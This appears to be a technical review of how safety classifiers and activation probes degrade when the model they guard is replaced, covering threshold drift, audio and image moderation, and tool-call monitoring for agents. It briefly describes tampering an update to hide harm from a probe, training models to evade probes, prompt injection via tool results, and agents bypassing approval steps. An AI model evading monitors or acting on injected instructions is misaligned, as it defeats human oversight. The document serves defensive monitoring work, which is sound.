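A developer can check for the problem without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many the classifier flags at its old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A test based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

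Comparing the two models' internal geometry is a poor substitute for this count. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one and found that it differed by 17° to 35° in the distilled successors, with no clear relation to the change in AUROC. False alarms did rise at the probes' default threshold. From a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

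Duan's reassuring figures for quantization are incomplete because they don't include the false-positive rate at an unchanged threshold. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of pruning, another compression method, which removes some of a model's weights. In that study, a frozen probe flagged a smaller share of prompts after pruning.

The studies still disagree about how often AUROC itself falls. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA and saw a median loss of about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's 0.037. They call the difference unexplained. They chose the best layer for each model and trained their probes on 4,000 prompts, while Duan used six fixed layers and at most 1,000 examples for each task. At other layers, AUROC in Shire and Kim's study fell by as much as 0.11. Better layer choice and more training data may explain the smaller loss, but the two studies differ in too many other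 ways to be sure.

### Which successors move the scores most

The early steps of turning a base model into an assistant seem to harm probes the most. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example replies (the supervised stage), train it on people's preferences between replies, and sometimes add reinforcement learning. Shire and Kim tested each step separately on OLMo 2, using a probe trained on the model from just before that step. The supervised stage multiplied the probe's false-positive rate by 5.9, while each of the next two steps changed it by about 5%. The prompt format also changed at the supervised stage, so the new weights may not explain the whole increase.

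Two anonymous studies from October 2026, both summarised by Shire and Kim, have similar findings. *Fighting the Drift* compared frozen probes with newly fitted ones at each stage of post-training for OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. Most of the gap between them appeared after the supervised stage. *The Base Case* tested probes on OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B, with a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. The probes kept their ranking of inputs, but the false-positive rate drifted, though less when the update started from an already post-trained model. A developer replacing a finished assistant with a lightly revised version should therefore expect less trouble than one whose probe was trained on the base model, although the probe can still go wrong, as it did between the two Mistral Instruct versions.

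The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. Shire and Kim trained a Mistral base model on either general instructions or safety data, for the same number of steps. After 25 steps on one safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. More training did not raise the rate further. The researchers tentatively suggest that safety training moves even harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once. If the pattern holds, an update meant to make the model safer is among the most likely to disrupt its probe.

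All these successors descend from the model the probe was trained on, or from a close relative. An old probe is close to useless on a model trained separately from scratch, even when its weights fit that model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, so a probe trained on one will run on the other. When Bakker and Louizos tried this, the probes performed at chance on trivia questions and had an average AUROC of 0.64 on questions about whether a reply was safe.

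### Repairs

The repair that takes the least work is to reset T. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the successor, sorts the new scores, and places T so that 1% of them reach it. In eight of Shire and Kim's first nine results, the false-positive rate had at least doubled. Resetting T brought the rate across all nine back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target on average. The reset does not guarantee the old recall. For the Mistral base model, recall was 0.40 before the update and 0.35 after the reset. The developer would have a probe nearly as good as the old one without changing its weights.

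The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless traffic on which the developer wants the 1% rate. *The Base Case* found that resetting the threshold did not achieve the target rate when the prompts came from a different population. With 1,000 stored prompts, the new threshold depends on only about ten of them, so a larger set gives a steadier threshold.

Setting the threshold T from unlabelled live traffic is riskier, because that traffic also contains harmful prompts. One method adjusts T so that the classifier flags the same share of traffic as before the update. If the share of harmful prompts rises from 1% to 5% at the same time, the method counts the extra harmful prompts as drift and raises T too far. In Shire and Kim's simulation of this case, recall fell to between 0.21 and 0.32.

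Deliberate tampering may not show up in the count of flagged harmless prompts or in AUROC, because someone who controls the update could train the model to hide one category of harm from the probe.

If AUROC has fallen, moving the threshold can't restore it. Duan tried a second repair, realignment, which also needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation vector into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then reads the translated activations:

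s = w·(A·h_new) + b

In a set of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. That standard was lenient, but recovery was often nearly complete. Probes for personal information, which had lost about 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, so the matrix relied on a real correspondence between the models.

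Shire and Kim judged realignment by the false-positive rate and got a much worse result. They tried two ways of fitting A in 27 cases, including nine fine-tunes of their own. With ridge regression, which penalises large entries in A, the false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. It was off by that much in 13 cases when they restricted A to rotations and reflections.

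These findings are compatible, because a matrix can restore the order of the scores without restoring their scale. For instance, regression tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which narrows their spread. In the normal example, a spread 20% narrower would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.2%. Shire and Kim did not establish that this was the cause. Their probes had also lost almost no AUROC before realignment, so they had little of the damage that realignment repaired for Duan. A developer who uses realignment should measure the false-positive rate afterwards and, if necessary, reset T using the translated scores. Even the ranking may not fully recover. In *Fighting the Drift*, label-free alignment closed much of the gap to a newly fitted probe, but sometimes left the old probe worse than before.

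Bakker and Louizos propose building an anchored probe from the start. It reads the angles between the current item's activations and those of a few hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors, instead of reading h directly. In their fine-tuning experiments, the AUROC of these probes fell by at most 0.04, and by at most about 0.01 on the larger model.

Anchored probes can also transfer between separately trained models, because each model can process the same anchors. On two safety datasets, probes trained and tested on the same model had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.88, and transferred probes had 0.86 and 0.84. This gives a developer with no labels for the new model a useful start, but recall at a fixed false-positive rate fell by more than AUROC did. Transfer to some other model families was much weaker, with an AUROC as low as 0.58, though that estimate is imprecise because that model wrote few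 unsafe replies.

The remaining option is to refit the probe on the successor's activations, and there is strong evidence that this works. In Duan's check of 42 cells, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the frozen probe had lost. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that even after researchers trained models specifically to lower a probe's score, a fresh probe could still detect the same property about as well as before. Updates seem to move the information about harm within the activations far more often than they remove it.

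Refitting takes little work if the probe reads only prompts. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the guarded model, so the developer can keep the old labels, run the same prompts through the successor, and fit the weights w and bias b again. A probe that reads replies needs more work. The developer can run the old model's labelled replies through the successor, but the successor didn't write them, so a reliable refit also needs new replies from the successor and new labels. In either case the refitted probe produces scores on a new scale, so the developer has to set the threshold T again.

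## Images and audio

When a successor model accepts photographs or speech, an old text classifier can process only the text that comes with them. It can still flag an exchange if the text alone is harmful. If the harm is in a photograph, the classifier may receive only an ordinary question. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) reports that the text classifier Aegis Guard 2.0 had an F1 score of 0.775 on text replies from the WildGuard test set and 0 on SPA-VL, a set of conversations about images.

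A developer can respond in three ways:

1. Convert the new medium to text and keep the old classifier. A speech recogniser writes out the recording, or a captioning model describes the picture. The developer puts that text into the conversation in place of the original, and the old classifier scores it as usual.
2. Add a classifier for the new medium. It scores the picture or recording while the old classifier scores the words, and a rule combines the two scores.
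3. Train one classifier that reads everything. It receives the words, pictures and recordings together and gives a single verdict.

Converting images and audio to text requires no new training labels. A separate classifier needs labelled pictures or recordings, but it can be simple, because *SafeVision* (2025) reports that small vision-language models often do worse than traditional image classifiers. A single classifier for all media also needs labelled combinations of media, and it is the only option that replaces the old text classifier.

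### Speech and transcripts

When OpenAI added speech to GPT-4o, it relied mainly on converting audio to text. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's existing moderation classifier read transcripts of what users and the model said. But the model could also imitate a user's voice, which a transcript would not show. OpenAI therefore added a classifier that stopped the output if the voice was not an approved one, and filters that blocked music.

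OpenAI has since replaced those voice models. GPT-Live-1 became the default for paying users in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run on both sides of the conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Some of the safeguards are new and specific to voice, but OpenAI does not say whether they process the sound or a transcript. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 for outside developers in May. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that classifiers monitor sessions in the same service and can halt them.

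A transcript drops the speaker's tone, age and identity, and every sound that isn't speech. This can cause false alarms as well as misses, because a joking threat may look real as text. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on three months of TikTok traffic in more than 100 languages. One version of their classifier received a transcript and some contextual metadata. The others received the same metadata, with the audio instead of the transcript. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence.

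| Policy | Items | Transcript | Audio, main model frozen | Audio, whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | about 45,500 | 0.447 | 0.488 | 0.554 |
| Violence | about 117,400 | 0.559 | 0.562 | 0.580 |

The case for audio is fairly good for sexual content but weak for violence. Replacing the transcript with audio added 0.041 for sexual content and almost nothing for violence, and training the whole model produced larger gains. Ye and colleagues also warn that the comparison doesn't separate the value of tone from the effects of transcription errors or better adaptation to the policy.

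A more accurate speech recogniser may not close the gap. The same team trained two audio models on the same budget, one mostly on transcription and the other with more questions about sounds and meaning. The transcription-heavy model had a lower error rate on a multilingual speech test (20% against 30%) but also a lower moderation score on sexual content (0.459 against 0.565). This suggests that word error rate is a poor way to choose an audio classifier, though both models received audio directly, so the comparison didn't test transcripts.

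Tone is especially hard to recover from words. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) measured how much systems' decisions changed when they received audio and not just a transcript, across 206 test conditions with a vocal cue. For a speech recogniser feeding a text model, the change was 0.01 on the study's scale, indistinguishable from zero. Keeping fillers and repetitions in the transcript made no difference, while adding tags for emotion and background sounds raised the figure to 0.06. The text models were general-purpose, not safety classifiers, but a safety classifier that reads the same transcript has no more information.

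A classifier that accepts audio may still not use the tone, because a speech model can rely mostly on the words. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) suggests training speech models on pairs of recordings that differ only in delivery, such as a sincere and a sarcastic reading of the same sentence. A developer could use similar pairs to test an audio classifier. If the classifier always gives both recordings the same score, it is probably ignoring the delivery.

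### Separate classifiers for words and sounds

Some rules depend on the speaker and the words together. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, give the example of sexual content in a child's voice. Their system runs two classifiers in parallel. SoundGuard reads the recording and scores cues such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or gunfire. The other part transcribes the speech and scores the text for harms such as fraud or sexual content. Written rules then combine the scores, for example:

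block if p(child's voice) ≥ 0.5 and p(sexual content) ≥ 0.5

The developer can change a rule without retraining either classifier, but accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. On the team's own benchmark, it averaged 0.87 with every threshold at 0.5, and about 0.4 or lower with thresholds of 0.1 or 0.9.

On the benchmark's speech recordings, AudioGuard got both the voice and the content right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Gemini 3 and 29% for GPT-Audio. Those figures exaggerate the difference in moderation ability. On content alone, AudioGuard was right 93.6% of the time and Gemini 3 93.4%, so nearly all of the gap between them came from recognising the voice. The task included naming celebrities, and the team had trained SoundGuard on more than 6,000 known voices. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, and a similar rule may have lowered GPT-Audio's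 score.

The benchmark also can't show how often a transcript is enough, because Kang and colleagues kept only harmful recordings that transcript-based moderation had missed. Many other audio benchmarks have the opposite problem, because they consist of written attacks read aloud, which a transcript captures well. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a single classifier for text, images, video and audio. The larger version had an F1 of more than 0.99 on Jailbreak-AudioBench, a set of audio jailbreaks, but only 0.45 on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech in many languages.

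Converting speech to text may itself require some retraining. Speech recognisers drop punctuation and get words wrong, so their transcripts differ from the clean text that most classifiers were trained on. Kang and colleagues reproduced these errors by converting training text to speech and back. Training on the result raised their text classifier's average accuracy from 0.917 to 0.948.

### Pictures and captions

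*UNIVID* (2026), which describes a video moderation system, points out that captions give human moderators readable evidence and that other tools can reuse them. But its developers trained their captioning model on the moderation policies, whereas a general captioning model may describe a kitchen and leave out the label on a bottle. It may also describe a page of text without copying the words, which would hide attacks such as those in FigStep, a benchmark that puts harmful instructions inside images.

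There is less evidence on captions than on transcripts. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) describes both captioning thumbnail images and giving them directly to the model, and says direct input should be more accurate when the image contains critical information. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested two text-reading models on captions from three captioning models. Adding five labelled precedents to the input raised one model's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the captions and the answer format. The paper also lists scores for systems given the original media, but says the inputs differ too much for a direct comparison.

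### Harm from harmless parts

A picture and a sentence that are each harmless can be harmful together. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) requires that questions of this kind seem innocent to someone who hasn't seen the picture. One of its pictures shows a person standing at the edge of a high rooftop, looking down. A user might send it with the question "How far down is it from here?"

- The text classifier reads a question that any tourist might ask, and passes it.
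- An image classifier finds no weapon or injury, and passes the photograph.
- A rule that blocks when either classifier flags something has nothing to act on. Lowering both thresholds would also catch tourists and roofers.
- With captioning, the result depends on the caption. "A person stands at the edge of a high roof, looking down" gives the old classifier a chance to recognise a risk of self-harm, while "a city skyline at dusk" doesn't.
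- A classifier that reads both the photograph and the question has the necessary information, but it may still miss the connection if its training data had no such pairs.

The training data also need harmless questions about the same pictures, which the paper's method produces. Otherwise a classifier could learn to flag every picture of a rooftop.

Several pictures that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Its test had 287 harmful sets of pictures and 287 harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 16% of the harmful sets and Llama Guard 4 caught 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94%, but it also flagged a third of the harmless sets.

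The moderation service's low score may come partly from how the team tested it. The service takes one image at a time, so they merged each set into a single image. When they did the same for GPT-5.4, its recall fell from 76% to 59%.

Lv and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, on 2,294 such sets of pictures. This raised its recall from 45% to 92% and its false-positive rate from 4% to 10%. The training and test sets came from the same collection, so recall on real traffic could be lower.

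### How classifiers that accept images compare

A classifier can accept images and still judge them badly. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, compares many such classifiers with its own. These are some of the F1 scores. UnsafeBench (2,040 items) and the weapons set contain only pictures, while VLSBench (2,241 items) pairs pictures with questions whose wording reveals little.

| Classifier | UnsafeBench | Weapons | VLSBench |
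|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.43 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| LLaVAShield | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SingGuard, 8B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision may be able to recognise a gun despite its score of 0.003. Meta trained it to judge conversations about images, and a photograph of a gun with no request attached may not break its rules. *GuardReasoner-VL* reports that classifiers trained on pairs of text and image generally perform poorly on images alone. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), one classifier that accepts images also failed almost completely on a set of harmful images, with an F1 of 0.005, while two others had 0.66 and 0.71.

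A good score on images alone doesn't predict a good score on image-text pairs. GuardReasoner-VL leads on UnsafeBench but is far behind LLaVAShield on VLSBench. A developer should therefore test both, including pairs in which neither part is harmful alone. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the SIUO benchmark for those pairs.

### Models that produce images

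The old output classifier can still process the output of a successor model that accepts images but writes only text, though it may lack some of the context. A successor that produces images needs an output classifier that can process them and has been trained on labeled examples of generated images.

Labels for uploaded pictures are a poor substitute for labels for generated ones. Uploading a real news photograph of a politician's arrest is usually harmless, but generating a realistic picture of an arrest that never happened could deceive people. *UniSAFE* (2026) therefore includes a category for forgery and manipulation, and separates tasks with image output from tasks with text output. For each category, it lists what a model should not generate and what it may generate, such as educational material.

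*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) includes image-editing tasks that start with a harmless picture and an instruction to turn it into a harmful one. A classifier may need the original picture and the instruction, as well as the result, to judge whether an edit is deceptive. The distinction between processing and generating also applies to audio. OpenAI needed its voice classifier because GPT-4o could produce speech, and a model that only processed speech would not have created that risk.

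### Whether new media reduce accuracy on text

A developer who replaces a text classifier with one for all media could lose accuracy on text, which may still make up most of the traffic. Zhu and colleagues report scores for three related families of classifiers: GuardReasoner for text, GuardReasoner-VL for text and images, and GuardReasoner-Omni for all four media. The table shows their average F1 on text alone.

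| Text task and model size | Text only | Text and images | All four media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, 3B | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.838 |
| Prompts, 7B or 8B | 0.808 | 0.800 | 0.820 |
| Replies, 3B | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.753 |
| Replies, 7B or 8B | 0.773 | 0.758 | 0.750 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that covering more media did not reduce performance on text. That fits the scores for prompts, but the scores for replies fell slightly with each extension. The base models and training data also changed between the families, so the added media may not have caused either trend.

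*SingGuard* found no loss on text. Its 8B classifier averaged 0.874 on text prompts and 0.877 on text replies, compared with 0.867 and 0.860 for the best text-only classifiers in its tests. Text made up about four fifths of its training data, which may have helped. Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 than Llama Guard 3 on text prompts in tests by Zhu and colleagues (0.63 against 0.68), but Meta's own tests found a clear improvement on English replies.

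None of these comparisons isolates the effect of adding the other media, which would require training the same base model on the same text with and without them. The losses that appear are mostly small. A developer who can't accept even a small loss can keep the old classifier for text-only conversations and send the rest to the new one. The choice of classifier has to depend on the whole conversation, because a text-only message may refer to a photograph from an earlier turn.

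## Tool calls and agent actions

A text classifier can process a tool call, though not a photograph, because the call is a short piece of structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. When a successor model works as an agent, it generates these calls, other software runs them, and the results are added to the model's input before it generates its next step. A trajectory is the full record of messages, calls and results in one task.

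The old classifier will return a score for any part of a trajectory, but the score may mean little. It was trained on chat data to recognise harmful wording, while an agent's action is usually harmful because of what the call does, such as deleting files or moving money. Harm can also occur partway through a task. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* points out that an agent can return a correct, harmless answer after using resources without permission. Llama Guard and similar classifiers judge the last message of a conversation, whereas *AgentDoG* (2026) counts a trajectory as unsafe if any step is unsafe. A classifier has to judge each call before it runs to prevent the harm rather than just record it.

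### One refund call, five situations

Suppose a shop's support agent proposes this call:

refund(order = 1182, amount = 240, to = gift card 7731)

Nothing in the wording is harmful. Whether the call should run depends on what came before it and on who owns what.

| Situation | Should the call run? | What the classifier needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The customer owns the order and the card, and confirmed this refund | Yes | Who owns both, and what the customer confirmed |
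| The customer asked only whether the order qualifies for a refund | No | The customer's request |
| A note hidden in a tool result told the agent to use this card | No | Where the instruction came from, and whose card it is |
| The order belongs to another customer | No | The owner of the order |
| The customer confirmed, but an earlier attempt timed out | Not until the shop knows whether the first refund went through | Earlier calls and their results |

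Jiao and Anderson (2026) give a similar example in *Agent Safety from Within*. An agent reconciling an invoice pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review.

A classifier that reads only the call receives the same input in all five situations, so it must give them all the same score, even after retraining. If 20 of 1,000 such calls are unauthorised, the classifier can either flag all 1,000 and raise 980 false alarms, or flag none and miss all 20. The most accurate score it could learn is 0.02 for every call. Retraining can help only after the developer adds something to the input that differs between the situations.

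Some of the missing facts are in the trajectory, including the customer's request, the source of an instruction and the earlier calls. Others, such as the owner of the gift card, may exist only in the shop's database. The facts must also come from a trustworthy source, because a hidden note could claim that the customer has already approved the refund. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore reads ownership only from the application's records, never from the agent's text. In this system, a customer's confirmation covers one exact call and works once.

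### How chat classifiers do on actions

Even when the input contains the necessary facts, a classifier built for chat may not use them. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built TS-Bench, a benchmark that tests this one step at a time. They collected trajectories from existing agent-safety datasets and labelled each proposed call safe, controversial or unsafe. Each item includes the user's request, the earlier steps, the available tools and the proposed call. Some calls are unsafe because the user wants something harmful, and others because text in a tool result has hijacked a harmless task. An unsafe call may use a harmful tool or pass dangerous arguments to an ordinary one.

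The table gives F1, with recall in brackets, counting controversial calls as unsafe. AgentHarm tests harmful requests from users, while ASB and AgentDojo include attacks that inject a malicious task into a harmless one.

| Classifier | Built for | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 0.86 (81%) | 0.25 (15%) | 0.33 (22%) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Chat | 0.86 (85%) | 0.14 (8%) | 0.03 (2%) |
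| ShieldAgent | Agents | 0.83 (96%) | 0.54 (52%) | 0.59 (97%) |
| Safiron | Agents' plans | 0.46 (32%) | 0.40 (33%) | 0.53 (56%) |
| TS-Guard | Single tool calls | 0.90 (97%) | 0.95 (94%) | 0.86 (89%) |

The two chat classifiers missed most of the unsafe calls in ASB and AgentDojo. Even their AgentHarm scores are less impressive than they look, because about 72% of the calls in that set are unsafe and a classifier that flagged every call would have an F1 of 0.84. ShieldAgent did no better than that on AgentHarm. On AgentDojo it caught nearly every unsafe call, but its accuracy of 61% implies that it flagged about 54% of the safe ones. The equivalent figure for TS-Guard is about 7%.

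Mou and colleagues trained their own classifier, TS-Guard, by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled steps, rewarding it for correctly judging whether the request was harmful, the call was linked to an attack, and the call was safe. Some of those steps came from other parts of ASB, which probably helped its score there. None came from AgentDojo, so the 0.86 on that set is better evidence that the training carries over to new environments. It also suggests that much of the chat classifiers' failure came from unfamiliarity with the material, which retraining can fix.

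In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran five models on ordinary tool-use tasks, kept the successful runs, and edited each one to introduce one of 12 risks. These range from prompt injection and leaked credentials to a tool description with an argument's type removed. Each resulting trace stops at the edited step. The researchers asked for a safe or unsafe verdict, with and without a list of the risks in the prompt.

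| Model | Recall, no list | False-positive rate, no list | Recall, with list | False-positive rate, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14% | 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 4% | 1% | not tested | not tested |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 7% | 1% | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 83% | 65% | 50% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88% | 86% | 92% | 90% |

(Recall here is the plain average over the 12 risks. The paper's own averages differ from it for several models.)

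The chat classifiers let almost everything through, while the general-purpose models flagged far too much. Part of the chat classifiers' problem is how they define harm. Llama Guard 3 is meant to flag content policy violations, and a missing type description isn't one. It did catch every leak of a user's personal information. Adding the list of risks to its prompt raised its recall on leaked API keys from 35% to 82% without retraining, but raised its recall on prompt injections only from about 3% to about 4%.

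Changing the question made more difference for some models. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3 14B to choose between "benign" and four kinds of risk, its recall was 83% and its false-positive rate fell to 16%. Other Qwen3 models also improved sharply, but GPT-5 mini classified only about 10% of the harmful traces correctly. The paper gives no results for the chat classifiers on this version of the test, because some of them have fixed output formats.

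A classifier's results on chat attacks poorly predict its performance on actions. Across the models, TraceSafe scores correlated at 0.80 with scores on a test of finding errors in text written from structured data, but at only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues conclude that a classifier has to parse the nested data in a trace before it can judge the intent.

### Training on trajectories

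*AgentDoG* describes a larger attempt at retraining for agents. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory generated more than 100,000 artificial trajectories using about 10,000 tools. For each trajectory, its software chose a source of risk, a type of mistake and a resulting harm, then wrote a task around them. Quality checks removed nearly half of the trajectories. The laboratory fine-tuned three general models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe.

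Jiao and Anderson compared the 4-billion-parameter version with two chat classifiers on six benchmarks. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. When the two groups are the same size, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.33.

| Classifier | R-Judge | ASSEBench | ATBench | OpenAgentSafety | TraceSafe | AgentDojo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
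| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Jiao and Anderson's probe | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

AgentDoG scored well above Llama Guard 3 on three benchmarks, slightly above it on OpenAgentSafety, and below it on TraceSafe and AgentDojo. Training a classifier on a large set of agent trajectories evidently doesn't prepare it for every kind of agent.

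The probe in the last row reads the activations of a separate, frozen Qwen3 model, so replacing the guarded model wouldn't change the probe's weights. The probe had an advantage over the other three classifiers because Jiao and Anderson trained it on other items from the same six benchmarks. When they held out each benchmark in turn for testing, its average macro-F1 fell to 0.63, close to AgentDoG's 0.61 in the same test. Labelled examples from the agent's own setting therefore added about 18 points of macro-F1, more than the choice between these two designs did.

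Jiao and Anderson also tested whether classifiers miss the relevant facts or register them without using them. They used pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions. In one trajectory of each pair, the description of the tool the agent called was missing a detail, which made the call unsafe. The outputs of three existing classifiers ranked the unsafe trajectory higher no more often than chance, but a linear probe on the same classifiers' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. This failure can be repaired because the information had reached the classifier. In the refund example, a classifier that reads only the call never receives the information it needs.

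The models' internal directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly at right angles. Training a classifier on more harmful content may therefore do little to help it detect unsafe tool calls, and a developer would need examples of both.

Adapting a classifier to a new kind of agent may not require much data. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adds risk categories for two products. For OpenClaw, an agent that works across applications, these include bypassing an approval step and contaminating session memory. For the coding agent Codex, they include destructive changes to a user's files. The paper reports that new versions of its classifier, trained on about 1,000 selected examples, perform comparably to GPT-5.4. Two of the test sets use the same expanded list of categories, which probably favours its classifier.

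### Checking the text or the call

A developer could instead keep checking only the agent's text, assuming that a model that writes harmless text will also act harmlessly. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compared this with checking the call itself, using 400 tool-use scenarios and four models. In the text-only condition, the checker allowed or blocked the tool based only on the agent's text. In the pre-call condition, the checker also received the proposed tool, its arguments and the agent's reasoning. A third condition sent blocked calls back to the agent so that it could revise its plan. The table shows how often the agents carried out unsafe calls.

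| Check | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Text only | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Call, before it runs | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Call, with a revised plan | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

On average, checking the call was hardly better than checking the text, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.744). The paper's headline result is that pre-call checking with revised plans cut unsafe calls by 33% compared with no check. None of the checks reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, which stayed at 70% to 71%.

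Results differed between models, which the averages don't show. For Claude, the text check worked better, apparently because Claude rarely calls a tool after refusing in writing. For the other three models, the text was a poor predictor of the action. A developer who chose a text check because it worked well on the old model would need to retest it on the new one.

A new model can give safer written answers than its predecessor and still make more unsafe tool calls. GPT-5.3 failed the study's test of written answers 9.4% of the time, against 17.0% for GPT-5.2, but with no pre-call check it carried out unsafe calls twice as often as GPT-5.2. The same check removed 35% of GPT-5.2's unsafe calls and 21% of GPT-5.3's. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3, which OpenAI designed for agentic coding, may simply use tools more readily.

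### From simulated tools to real ones

Harmful agent trajectories are scarce, so developers often generate them, using a language model to simulate the tools' replies. A classifier trained on these trajectories might learn quirks of the simulation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the AI company Reflection AI, with a probe trained on the activations of Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe is a small recurrent network, so its score at each token also depends on earlier tokens in the conversation.

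A language model split the 52,387 training conversations into more than a million labelled passages. With the thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set. Kimi K3, a general language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labels produced by the same process as the test labels.

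To test transfer, the researchers trained probes on one kind of trajectory and ran them on another. They scored the probes by AUROC over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Score | Score of a probe with better-matched training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Tools that really ran | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Tools that really ran | Simulated tools | 0.948 | 0.947 |
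| Trajectories by DeepSeek V4.1 | Trajectories by Beam | 0.897 | 0.926 |
| Generated attacks only | Deployment and vendor data | 0.698 | 0.836 |

Training with simulated tools worked almost as well as training with real ones, and the small difference could be due to chance. The source of the tasks mattered much more. A probe trained only on generated attacks did poorly on conversations from deployment and from outside vendors. Including some of those conversations in a training set of similar size raised the probe's score on such conversations by 0.138 and lowered its score on generated attacks by only 0.007. A developer with a limited labelling budget would probably gain more from examples of real traffic than from more realistic simulated tools.

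The DeepSeek result is the most relevant to replacing a model. Every probe read Beam's activations, whichever model had written the trajectory, so the loss of 0.029 came from differences in the trajectories. A successor that acts differently could cause a similar loss, in addition to the loss caused by applying an old probe to new activations.

The labels also need to mark where the harm occurs. In a matched comparison, probes trained with one label per passage scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, against 0.641 for probes trained with one label per conversation. The conversation-label probes were slightly better at deciding whether a whole conversation contained harm. *ATBench* (2026) labels only whole trajectories, so a good score on it doesn't show that a classifier could stop an agent in time. Even the main Reflection AI probe raised its first alert before or during the first harmful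 passage in only about two thirds of harmful conversations.

### Rules for tool calls

Software can check some properties of a tool call exactly, without a classifier. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) put three such checks between the agent and its tools. They test whether the call's arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is redundant. When a call fails a check, the agent receives an explanation and can try again. On a benchmark of 580 scenarios, the checks corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But most of those failures were ordinary mistakes, such as cancelling an order before checking whether it was eligible, so the result provides little evidence about misuse.

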